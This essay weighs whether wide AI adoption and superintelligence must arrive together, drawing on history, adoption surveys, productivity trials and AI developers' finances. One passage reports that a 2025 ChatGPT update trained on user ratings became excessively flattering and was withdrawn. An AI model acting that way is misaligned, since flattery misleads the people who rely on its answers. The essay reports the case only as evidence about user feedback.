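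A third difference from electrification is that AI can help firms adopt it. An AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records, convert old files and answer employees' questions about the new system, whereas an electric motor couldn't redraw a factory's floor plan. Sarma and colleagues allow for this possibility, which would most help firms that can't afford consultants. It would speed up the technical work of installation more than the decisions managers have to make, such as which department loses staff and who is responsible for mistakes.

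The history of the personal computer suggests that low set-up costs don't guarantee quick productivity gains. Companies could put one on a desk without rebuilding anything, and millions did. But David describes how many offices used them as terminals for an old mainframe, or to do existing tasks slightly better, without reorganising work. From 1988 to 1996, total factor productivity in the United States (output relative to labour and capital combined) grew by only 0.11% a year. An employee who uses a chatbot to write the same reports for the same meetings is making a similarly limited change, as was the mill that used a new motor to turn its old shafts. "AI isn't plug-and-play," McElheran told MIT Sloan, adding that the necessary changes are particularly difficult for established firms.

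New firms have fewer old buildings and machines to replace when they adopt a technology. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built an electrically powered factory with six wings in Connecticut. Devine thinks the company would have been unlikely to choose that layout if it had needed shafts and belts to carry power into each wing. AI developers are also young companies, so the history of electrification is compatible with slow adoption in hospitals and very fast adoption in AI laboratories.

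We also can't predict AI's timetable from electricity's. David found that the share of factory power supplied by motors on individual tools and machines grew by 26.2% a year between 1899 and 1914, and that a comparable measure for computers grew by 26.4% a year between 1979 and 1997. But he warned that the match was probably a coincidence, and that the later path of computers would depend on decisions nobody had yet made.

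### Three technologies that people held back

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases in which people gave up a technology they expected to profit from. A case qualifies only if they did so because of ethical objections, risks to other people, or similar concerns about harms that wouldn't directly affect them. A government that gave up superintelligence because it feared for its own country's survival, as Borretti thinks both China and the West have reason to do, might not qualify. Laws often determine whether a technology is given up, because they can stop people who don't share the concern.

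Human reproductive cloning became a practical possibility in February 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. They had replaced the nucleus of an egg with one from an adult sheep's cell. Within weeks, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people. In 2001 Britain made placing a cloned embryo in a woman's womb a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. Many other countries passed bans, and nobody has credibly reported a cloned child since. Scientists kept using the technique for other purposes. They cloned farm animals, produced human stem cells from cloned embryos in 2013, and announced cloned monkeys in 2018.

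Such restraint can fail if even one determined scientist with a modest laboratory ignores it. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, despite a broad scientific consensus against doing so. A Chinese court sent him to prison, but only after the children had been born.

Governments have stopped large companies from using nuclear power equipment that already worked. Austria had finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, but 50.5% of voters rejected it in November 1978 and it never opened. Germany got about a fifth of its electricity from nuclear power in 2010. After the Fukushima accident in Japan the next year, the German parliament set dates for closing every reactor in the country, and the last three shut in April 2023. The German government agreed to pay the owners about €2.4 billion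 in compensation.

About thirty countries operate nuclear reactors, and China is building many more, so Borretti is wrong to write that nuclear power is "effectively illegal everywhere". In some places, high construction costs have discouraged new reactors as much as public fear has, although those costs are partly due to safety rules. Germany and Austria show that a country can give up a valuable technology for decades, but they didn't stop other countries from using it.

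Genetically modified crops met resistance from governments, shoppers and supermarkets in Europe. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004. A World Trade Organization panel ruled against the EU in 2006, but since 2015 EU law has let each member state ban growing the crops, and more than half have done so in at least part of their territory. Europe kept importing genetically modified soya for animal feed, and its patients kept using insulin from genetically modified bacteria, which had been on sale since 1982. Brazil also tried to keep the crops out, but farmers in the south planted seed smuggled from Argentina, and the government gave in and legalised the harvest in 2003.

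| | Who could build it | How visible it was | Money forgone | Ordinary uses of the same science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human cloning** | Skilled fertility clinics and animal-cloning laboratories | An attempt is easy to hide, though a genetic test could identify a cloned child | Probably little, since few people wanted it and most attempts in animals failed | Animal cloning and stem-cell research continued |
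| **Nuclear power** | Governments and large electricity companies | Nobody can hide a commercial power station | Billions of euros in Germany, reduced by other sources of electricity | Nuclear medicine and research reactors continued |
| **Modified crops in Europe** | Seed companies and research laboratories, but any farmer could plant the seed | Tests detect the altered genes, but seed is easy to smuggle | Part of farmers' profits, every year | Medicines, research and imported feed continued |
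| **Frontier AI** | For now, a few companies with very large data centres | The buildings are easy to find, but not what the chips are doing | Possibly trillions of dollars, and perhaps a military advantage | People could keep using existing models |
| **Everyday AI use** | Almost anyone with a computer | Much of it looks like normal office work | Savings spread over millions of firms | This is the ordinary use |

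### What the cases imply for AI

Nuclear power is the closest match to frontier AI in who can build it and how easily a government can find them. A state could also restrain AI in the same way, by refusing a licence to a data centre as it can to a reactor. However, Germany could replace its reactors with coal, gas, wind and imported electricity, and it had no reason to fear attack because France kept its own. A country that gave up superintelligence might worry a great deal about a rival that didn't. The founders of Mechanize similarly attribute restraint over nuclear power to the availability of substitutes.

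Ordinary AI might be such a substitute. If existing and modestly better models can provide most of what customers want, customers give up less by refusing superintelligence, just as Germans still had electricity without reactors. Treating the two separately in policy would then make restraint easier to sustain. Ordinary AI wouldn't satisfy a government that wanted superintelligence for military reasons, or anyone who expected superintelligence to cure diseases that lesser systems couldn't.

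Cloning is the best precedent for banning one part of a scientific field while allowing the rest. Some countries let researchers create a cloned human embryo but not implant it, and the difference between the two is clear. AI has no equally natural boundary. Regulators could limit the computing used in training, but a better algorithm might produce the forbidden ability below the limit. There was also less incentive to pursue cloning, since no company expected to make a fortune from it and no army needed it.

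Genetically modified crops resemble everyday AI because ordinary users had to comply with the restrictions. Europe's farmers have mostly gone without these crops for more than 25 years, so widespread use of a profitable technology can be avoided even when competitors elsewhere adopt it. But Brazil's experience is probably a better guide to AI. Its farmers wanted the seed, could get it from a neighboring country, and could plant it without attracting much attention. An office worker can use a banned chatbot even more easily.

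These cases offer some support for the idea that governments could restrain frontier AI more easily than everyday AI use. But stopping superintelligence would probably require worldwide restraint despite enormous profits and military rivalry, and none of these cases combined all three.

It is also hard to know how often restraint works, because its failures are easier to see than its successes. People write about a forbidden technology if someone builds it, but if everyone refrains, there may be nothing to notice, and after a generation few remember that anyone was tempted. Some apparent successes may simply have been bad investments that nobody wanted to make. For example, we can't check whether cloning clinics would have been profitable.

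AI Impacts looks for cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching what they have written, and then picks promising ones to study. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint happens, but it can't show how often. To learn that, researchers would need a list of tempting technologies drawn up before anyone knew which ones people would build.

The people who choose the analogies usually have a view to defend. Borretti, who wants governments to prevent superintelligence, cites nuclear power, while the Mechanize founders, whose company sells automation, cite inventions that two people made independently in the same year. The electricity example is also biased, because historians study it for having eventually transformed industry. Anyone who compares AI with electricity therefore assumes that the gains will come and argues only about when.

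## How far AI has spread, and what it changes: usage data and experiments

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and several large surveys now track how people use it and its rivals. More than half of American employees use AI at work, but it assists with only about one working hour in twenty. Since ChatGPT's release, AI has gone from making mistakes in school mathematics to solving problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. The gap between this rapid progress and AI's limited use at work is the strongest evidence for treating wide use and superintelligence as separate in time, though it has more than one possible explanation.

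### Many users, few hours

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of American businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by late 2026, 25.0% had, and 28.2% expected to be using it within six months. The figure was about 9% in mid-2025, but part of the rise comes from a change in the question. Until November 2025, the bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026). It now asks about any business function, so a builder who uses a chatbot to write invoices also counts. With the new question, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) put use at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026.

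Businesses used to overestimate how quickly they would adopt AI. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share of businesses using it to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed's account of a government working paper. By late 2025 their predictions had become more accurate, and the latest share of businesses using AI is 2.3 percentage points above what they predicted six months earlier.

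These figures count every firm equally, whatever its size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts use at 18% of firms around the end of 2025, but at 32% when larger employers are given more weight. Surveys of workers give even higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares 18% of firms at the end of 2025 with about 41% of workers. Some employees probably use chatbots without the knowledge of the person who answers the firm's survey.

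Gallup polls employees on how often they use AI in their role. In August 2026, 53% used it at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page. The samples are large, with 23,717 employees in the February round, according to Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*.

To measure how heavily workers use AI, economists have to ask how much time they spend using it. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* found in August 2026 that 40.5% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but that workers overall spent 5.3% of their hours using it and saved 2.1%. In a 40-hour week, that saves the average worker about 50 minutes, or about two hours for each worker who uses AI. The estimates are rough because respondents choose from broad ranges, such as one to four hours a day, and judge for themselves how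 much time they saved, according to FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

| Measure for the United States | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI at all (Harvard University) | August 2026 | 60.8% |
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year (Gallup) | August 2026 | 53% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job (Harvard University) | August 2026 | 40.5% |
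| Business establishments that use AI (Lichtenberg, from Census data) | Late 2026 | 25.0% |
| Employees who use AI at work daily (Gallup) | August 2026 | 16% |
| Working hours in which people use generative AI (Harvard University) | August 2026 | 5.3% |
| Working hours saved (Harvard University) | August 2026 | 2.1% |

This table supports both the claim that AI is spreading at record speed (top rows) and the claim that it has changed little (bottom rows). Generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took, because most people already had a device to use it on, but changing how they spend the day takes longer.

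The share of work hours assisted by AI has grown, though unevenly. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* shows it rising from 4.1% in 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. It then fell to 5.3% in August. The share of workers using AI also fell, from 45.2% in May (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). Summer holidays don't easily explain this, since the survey question is simply ["Do you use Generative AI for your job?"]. Gallup's figure kept rising over the summer, so the fall may only reflect a change in who answered the survey.

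Most of this use has not changed how work is organised. Gallup found that users mainly write, edit and search for information with AI, and only 16% use it for coding. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) adds that most people who use AI frequently report no change in how much they collaborate or in their mental effort. In organisations that have adopted AI, 65% of employees say it has helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done. *The state of AI in 2026*, an August 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before.

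AI companies can also look at what their customers type. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, analysed a million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from August 2025. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 36% of them. In 39% of conversations, users handed over a whole task with little back-and-forth, up from 27% eight months earlier. Among businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software, 77% of use was automation of this broad kind. Some customers were already using AI quite deeply a year ago, but the data leave out people who use other AI models or none at all.

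### What happens when researchers control who gets AI

People may misjudge how much a tool helps them, so researchers have run randomized trials. In 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and brief instruction in using it, for *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*.

In one experiment, a group of consultants was given 18 short tasks on inventing and marketing a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks than those without it, worked 25% faster, and produced work that graders rated about 40% better. Weaker consultants gained the most. A second group had to advise a company on its brands, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The researchers had chosen a problem that GPT-4 was likely to get wrong. About 84% of the consultants without AI found the right answer, compared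 with 60 to 70% of those with it.

GPT-4 therefore helped with one piece of office work and made another worse, and skilled professionals didn't reliably notice the difference. But the exercise lasted only hours and had no real client, so it can't show whether a consulting firm earns more with AI. Today's models are also far better than GPT-4.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a more realistic trial in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 real tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%. Afterwards, they still thought AI had cut their time by about 20%.

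Sixteen people working on code they knew well don't represent all programmers, and the likely range for the slowdown was wide, from 2% to 39%. Their mistake about their own speed matters more here, because if experts can get even the direction of the effect wrong, the 2.1% of hours that workers say they save could also be well off.

METR then began a larger trial with newer tools. In February 2026 it reported that programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both results were consistent with no effect. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and those may have been the tasks where it helped most. This reluctance suggests the tools had become valuable, although the first trial showed that people can like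 a tool that slows them down.

Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues studied ordinary office work on a much larger scale in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025). They gave an AI assistant for email, meetings and documents to a random subset of 7,137 employees at 66 companies. After a few months, those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email. The researchers detected no other change in the amount or mix of work. Employees can read email faster on their own, but they need colleagues to agree before canceling a meeting. Because the trial gave the assistant to individuals, it didn't measure what a company would gain by redesigning a whole department around AI.

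### Output and jobs

If workers turned all the time they say they save into extra output, the economy would produce about 2% more. Spread over nearly four years, that would add roughly half a percentage point to annual growth, which economists would struggle to distinguish from normal fluctuations. Some of the saved time may instead go to longer breaks or unnecessary work.

So far, building data centres has had a clearer effect on the American economy than using AI. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used a Federal Reserve model to estimate how the economy would have looked without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumed that three-quarters of this extra spending went on imports, which don't count towards American output. On that basis, the construction boom raised GDP by about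 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of higher share prices.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI investment added much more to recent growth, about 1.3 percentage points, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). An estimate that high is hard to accept if most of the equipment comes from abroad. Either way, building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses the AI inside. Furman left productivity gains from AI out of the calculation and called the signs of them "debatable and not large".

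American productivity has been growing quite fast, at roughly 2.5% a year. But *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the apparent boom disappears after adjustment for how hard firms are working their existing staff and equipment. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), concludes that most of the improvement began before generative AI spread. A productivity J-curve may be hiding some gains.

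The effects on jobs are small overall and concentrated in a few places. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off well over a million people in a normal month. The count includes any layoffs that companies blamed on AI but would have made anyway, and it leaves out vacancies that employers decide not to fill. As of June, Goldman estimated the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month.

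Young people seem to be worst affected. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites an August 2026 Stanford University study in which employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% below the level otherwise expected. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that in August Goldman still described the effects as limited to a narrow set of industries and workers.

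Danish records allow a stricter test because researchers can link workers' survey answers about AI to what employers paid them. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that chatbots should affect, including software development, accounting and teaching. Users saved around 3% of their time, but the effect on their pay and recorded hours was close to zero, and the data ruled out an average effect larger than 1%. The records are good evidence about chatbots, but they stop in 2024, before AI agents were much use, so they are poor evidence about what employers can buy now.

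### Famous theorems and ordinary jobs

The Millennium Prize problem that AI solved in 88 hours was the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is whether the equations that describe flowing water and air can break down, with speeds that become infinite. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that they can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, Live Science reported that month. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof, and a computer checked it. Carollo and colleagues mention the result in a footnote as an example of AI speeding up research, in the same paper in which they find little effect on economy-wide productivity.

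AI can therefore have an extraordinary ability while most people's working days stay much the same. This gives only limited support to the idea that superintelligence and widespread deployment could arrive at different times, because superintelligence would have to far exceed people at virtually everything, and AI that is brilliant at mathematics but unreliable at bookkeeping does not. The most recent surveys of workers also date from August, the month before the proof appeared, so part of the gap between ability and use may exist because employers have had no time to react.

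Mathematics also suits AI because computers can check the answers, which makes even an unreliable system useful. If a system finds a valid proof once in every 1,000 attempts, and a program checks each of 10,000 attempts, the system will almost certainly succeed. The thousands of failures do no harm, and the system would be famous. Bookkeeping is harder to check. If a bookkeeper's day has 50 steps and an AI gets each one right 99% of the time, it will finish only about 61% of days without an error. Nobody will know which days went wrong unless a person checks the accounts, so the AI might not be worth installing.

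### Slow institutions or missing abilities?

Patel used to argue that AI use is shallow mainly because of what AI can't do, while Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise the organisations around it. If ability is the obstacle, use could deepen quickly once a reliable system arrives, but if institutions are, the gap between what AI can do and how people use it will widen as AI improves.

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which they used AI for. Workers used AI for a great many tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of the people doing the task used it. Nearly all of these people had access to the same chatbots, so the models' abilities can't fully explain why some used them and others didn't.

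Some of the differences look institutional. Clerical workers use AI less than one would expect from their work, and Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy and compliance rules and modest technical skills may hold them back. People with a lot of freedom in their jobs use it more than expected. In care and safety work, fear of liability may discourage use.

However, this evidence is about using AI for help, and people can easily do without a tool that saves a few minutes. Whether they choose to use it is weak evidence about whether AI could do the whole job. Appel and colleagues found another obstacle that fits both explanations. Companies that want AI to do complex work have to give it the right background information, which may be scattered across old systems and employees' memories. A company could fix this by tidying its records. But a good new employee would find out much of this information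 by asking around, so the problem could equally be an ability that the AI lacks.

Layoffs are a poor guide too. Sceptics quoted in Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, think bosses keep people for reasons that have little to do with output. Companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, according to Goldman research described by Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. A recession could therefore reveal that AI had been able to do some jobs for a while. Better evidence would come from comparisons like these:

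| What researchers could measure | If institutions are the obstacle | If abilities are missing |
|---|---|---|
| An AI gets the files, permissions and training of a new employee for six months, and reviewers judge its work without knowing who did it | Its work is as good as an employee's | It falls behind, mostly on long or vaguely defined tasks |
| How many people new firms hire, given that they have no old systems or staff to protect | Far fewer than established rivals with the same output | Nearly as many |
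| Hours of use at firms that have already approved AI, after a much better model comes out | They rise slowly whatever the model can do | They jump within months |
| Why workers stop using AI for a task | Rules, permissions or a manager's objection | Errors, and the time it takes to correct them |

The first comparison would be the most informative because it removes only the institutional barriers. Until someone runs it on a large scale, a mixed answer seems most likely. Unreliable work probably explains why few employers hand whole jobs to AI, while habits and rules explain much of why many people don't use the AI help already available.

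### Can people still decline?

About three-quarters of American establishments do not report using AI. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* finds that farming, transport and construction lag behind other US industries. Adoption has slowed among establishments with fewer than ten employees. The share of employees who use AI daily ranges from 44% in technology to 8% in the industry with the lowest use. These figures don't show that businesses are refusing AI, since some workers, such as roofers, may have few tasks a chatbot could help with.

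The differences between countries are larger still. Appel and colleagues found that Claude use per working-age person was seven times the world average in Israel and one-fifth of that average in Nigeria. Use rises strongly with income, so low use probably reflects poverty more than any decision to hold back. People in some countries may also prefer another company's chatbot.

Deliberate refusals to use AI have often been short. Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline at the end of March 2023, and the service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI made changes. JPMorgan Chase restricted its staff's use of ChatGPT the same year, then began giving them its own AI assistant in 2024. Hollywood's screenwriters won a longer-lasting restriction after a long strike in 2023, with a three-year contract under which studios could not make them use AI. The contract covered all the major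 studios, so none could gain an advantage over the others by requiring writers to use it.

If competition forces firms to adopt AI, those that hold back should lose customers to similar firms that adopt it. Researchers could test this by following matched pairs of firms for several years. For now, the pressure looks weak in most industries. In the earlier example, both accounting firms had to adopt AI because a firm that adopted it alone raised its earnings from 10 to 15. But 63% of companies report no effect on profit, so many real firms would still earn about 10 whether or not they adopted AI.

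## What the AI developers' own record shows: customers' money and AI used in-house

Most companies have yet to see AI raise their profits, but together they already pay AI developers tens of billions of dollars a year. If that money funds work on superintelligence, widespread use of AI helps bring superintelligence about. The link is weaker if developers can improve their models mainly by using AI in their own laboratories, with someone other than customers paying for the chips. The developers' financial accounts and reports on their own research offer some evidence about both possibilities.

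### Who pays for the next model

The clearest figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law required before the company could sell shares to the public, and from an amendment a week later. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier. Growth had slowed a little from the second quarter, when revenue was at least 14 times the previous year's, as Lipschultz and Metz (2026) reported from documents for investors. But third-quarter revenue was 47% above the second quarter's $11.6 billion, and at that rate it would more than quadruple in a year.

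Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Serving customers thus took less than $3 billion of computing over six months, while customers paid nearly four times that in the second quarter alone, enough to cover the whole half-year's computing bill, including research.

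Anthropic's whole computing bill in the third quarter was $9.9 billion, so it can't explain most of the $23.3 billion net loss, which Rubio-Licht attributes largely to computing costs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, traces an $80 billion loss in the first half to an accounting rule. Investors held notes that would turn into shares, and when the shares rose in value, Anthropic had to record a larger debt, although no money left the company. The third-quarter loss probably has a similar cause. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's cash flow in the first half was positive and that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised from investors.

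OpenAI has relied much more on investors. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarises press reports of OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which put its revenue at about $13 billion and its costs at $34 billion, so customers covered only about 38% of its spending. By August 2026 its revenue had reached an annual rate of over $40 billion, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). But Epoch AI reports that it had committed to spending about $50 billion on computing that year.

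Frontier research needs customers who pay a lot for AI, and a fairly small group of heavy users can do that without AI spreading widely through the economy. American workers use generative AI in only about 5% of their work hours, and much of the new demand for Anthropic's models in 2026 came from two products, the programming tool Claude Code and the office agent Cowork.

### Why a developer that expects AGI limits its chip orders

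Amodei told Patel in February that even a developer that expects a "country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years can be ruined if revenue from customers comes later than planned. He said that if Anthropic ordered $1 trillion of computing a year and its revenue turned out to be $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy.

Patel objected that a developer with real geniuses needn't wait for customers. If banks and drug companies were slow to hire the AI, it could start companies of its own or work on better AI. Amodei answered that extra chips bring diminishing returns. He imagined a developer that spends $100 billion a year on computing, half on training and half on serving customers who pay $150 billion, which leaves a profit of $50 billion. Moving another $20 billion into training would make its training budget 1.4 times as large. But models improve roughly with the logarithm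 of the computing used to train them, so the increase would bring only about 15% of the gain from a tenfold increase. The developer might do better to spend the $20 billion on serving customers or hiring engineers.

The logarithm describes how one model improves with more training. Patel was asking what millions of AI researchers might discover with the same chips, which the logarithm doesn't cover. Amodei's reply is convincing for a developer whose AI can't yet do much research by itself, but less convincing for one that already has those researchers.

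Amodei also explained why no developer uses all its chips for training. Customers' payments fund its frontier research, and without that revenue it couldn't raise money or sign contracts for the next year's chips. Nor can it stop training, because frontier research is a large part of why customers pay, and they would leave for a rival with a better model. In a milder example, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter partly because its models had fallen behind in practical quality.

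Anthropic has ordered more computing power as its sales have grown. In December 2025 it told investors that it would spend $180 billion on rented servers by 2029. Demand for Claude Code and Cowork then surged, and by September 2026 the company had signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion over about ten years, according to 龙's report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*. Mowshowitz put the commitments at roughly $800 billion by late October.

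Anthropic's earlier caution in ordering computing proved expensive. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry wasn't buying enough computing to meet demand. Dina's *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026) reports that by the third quarter, Anthropic was getting about half of its computing on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long ones, and that computing had risen from 48% to 58% of revenue. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, argues that OpenAI's Sam Altman was right to order more aggressively, but that is easier to say now that demand has grown. A developer that had ordered far too much might have gone out of business, a worse outcome than the premium Anthropic paid.

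Lenders will also pay for chips before there are enough customers to cover the cost. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines a $50 billion building plan that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annual revenue was running below $9 billion. Lenders put up nearly the whole sum. In the largest deal, they promised $34.5 billion to a company that buys chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The chip designer Broadcom agreed to absorb most losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stopped paying, and lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of that $30 billion. They wanted 8.5% on the remaining $4.5 billion, which had no such protection and would be repaid last.

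Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to hold back frontier AI in the near future. But the lenders were betting on future payments from customers, as investors do in the GATE model. Widespread deployment and the arrival of superintelligence would be causally separate only if someone were willing to pay for frontier AI without expecting any customers.

### Could frontier training continue if adoption stalled?

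A stall might at first give research more computing power. In Amodei's illustration, if customers wanted only half as much, serving them would take $25 billion of computing and bring in $75 billion. The developer would already have committed to $100 billion of computing, so it could use the other $75 billion for research, though it would lose $25 billion that year.

How long a developer could keep this up depends on its reserves. Suppose Anthropic starts with the $131 billion it had on hand and initially spends $9.9 billion a quarter on computing, two-thirds of it for research. For simplicity, the table leaves out wages, long-term contracts and the proceeds of the company's November share sale.

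| Customers | Computing | How long the reserves last |
|---|---|---|
| All leave | Research only, at the present scale | About 5 years |
| All leave | The whole bill stays the same | A little over 3 years |
| All leave | The whole bill grows fourfold a year | A little over 1 year |
| Keep paying $17 billion a quarter | The whole bill grows fourfold a year | About 18 months |
| Keep paying $17 billion a quarter | The whole bill stays the same | Indefinitely |

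Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. So the company could train models at its present scale for years without customers, but it couldn't keep expanding for long, even if its existing customers stayed.

Anthropic's contracts leave it less room than the table suggests. It expects to incur about $448 billion of its planned spending before the end of 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year, and warned investors that it may take on such obligations "based on revenue expectations that may not be realized". Its revenue is $68 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, so it would have to grow by about half to match that spending.

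That is still far from AI in every workplace. A computing bill of $105 billion a year is only about 0.2% of what the world's employers pay in wages. If that bill kept growing fourfold a year, it would pass $2.5 trillion, or about 5% of world wages, within three years. Developers can continue near today's scale with the customers they have, but to keep growing at their recent rate, they would need AI to spread much further.

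Some developers have other income, such as the advertising revenue Google and Meta can use to pay for AI research, but that income is limited too. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. To keep increasing their investment, they will have to borrow more or persuade shareholders to wait.

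A stall in adoption also wouldn't destroy the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. If demand for ordinary AI services collapsed, a government or a surviving developer might be able to buy computing power cheaply. A stall would slow most companies in the race towards superintelligence, but it might make continuing cheaper for a state with military reasons to do so.

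### Do users teach the models?

Customers may also help by showing developers where models fail. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its consumer apps to let it train on their conversations, presumably because it expected the data to be useful. But training on user feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to a ChatGPT model that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days and later acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

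Amodei described a way to improve models that needs no customers. Developers train them on practice tasks, such as mathematics contests and programming problems, and reward success. They hope that a wide enough variety of tasks will make the model good at new ones, so they don't try to cover every skill a customer might want. Variety had this effect in 2019, when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on text from across the internet rather than on a narrow collection.

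He was least certain about work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. Wide use might matter more there, because people who do the work every day can judge the results, while a developer can't easily write a program that does. AI research depends less on outsiders, because the developer's own staff are expert users and many results appear in the next experiment. If a developer lacked data from hospitals, its AI might remain mediocre at hospital administration and still become very good at designing AI.

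### How much does AI speed up AI research?

METR, which ran the trials with programmers, measures what models can do by their time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds in half its attempts. A model with a one-hour time horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes those people an hour, but it fails at such tasks as often as it succeeds.

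In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and publicly available models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued, they would reach 160 hours, a working month, in about nine months. Models also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

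These are many of the skills a developer needs for AI research. But the trend doesn't show why models are improving. Each year developers have been buying several times as much computing as the year before, largely with customers' money or loans against it, and this may explain a good deal of the progress. To find out how much AI contributes to its own development, researchers have to estimate how fast the work would go without it.

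Lines of code are a poor measure of how much AI helps researchers. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) listed several ways the count could mislead. AI might write twice as much code as a person would for the same purpose. It might speed people up more than twentyfold, but only on low-stakes code that nobody would have bothered to write before. Researchers might also produce code with AI because they enjoy it.

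Even a real gain in researchers' productivity speeds up progress by less than the same factor, because experiments still need chips. The same METR note guesses that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive before overall progress doubled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at around five, and gives about eight as the figure implied by the AI Futures Project's model. Anthropic has suggested that it would take roughly ten times the gain it observes, or about forty if that gain is fourfold. If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' productivity, each estimate implies a different result from a fourfold gain:

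| Estimate | Productivity gain needed to double the pace of progress | Pace of progress with a fourfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| METR's July note | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 1.8 times |
| AI Futures Project's model | 8 times | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic | About 40 times | 1.3 times |

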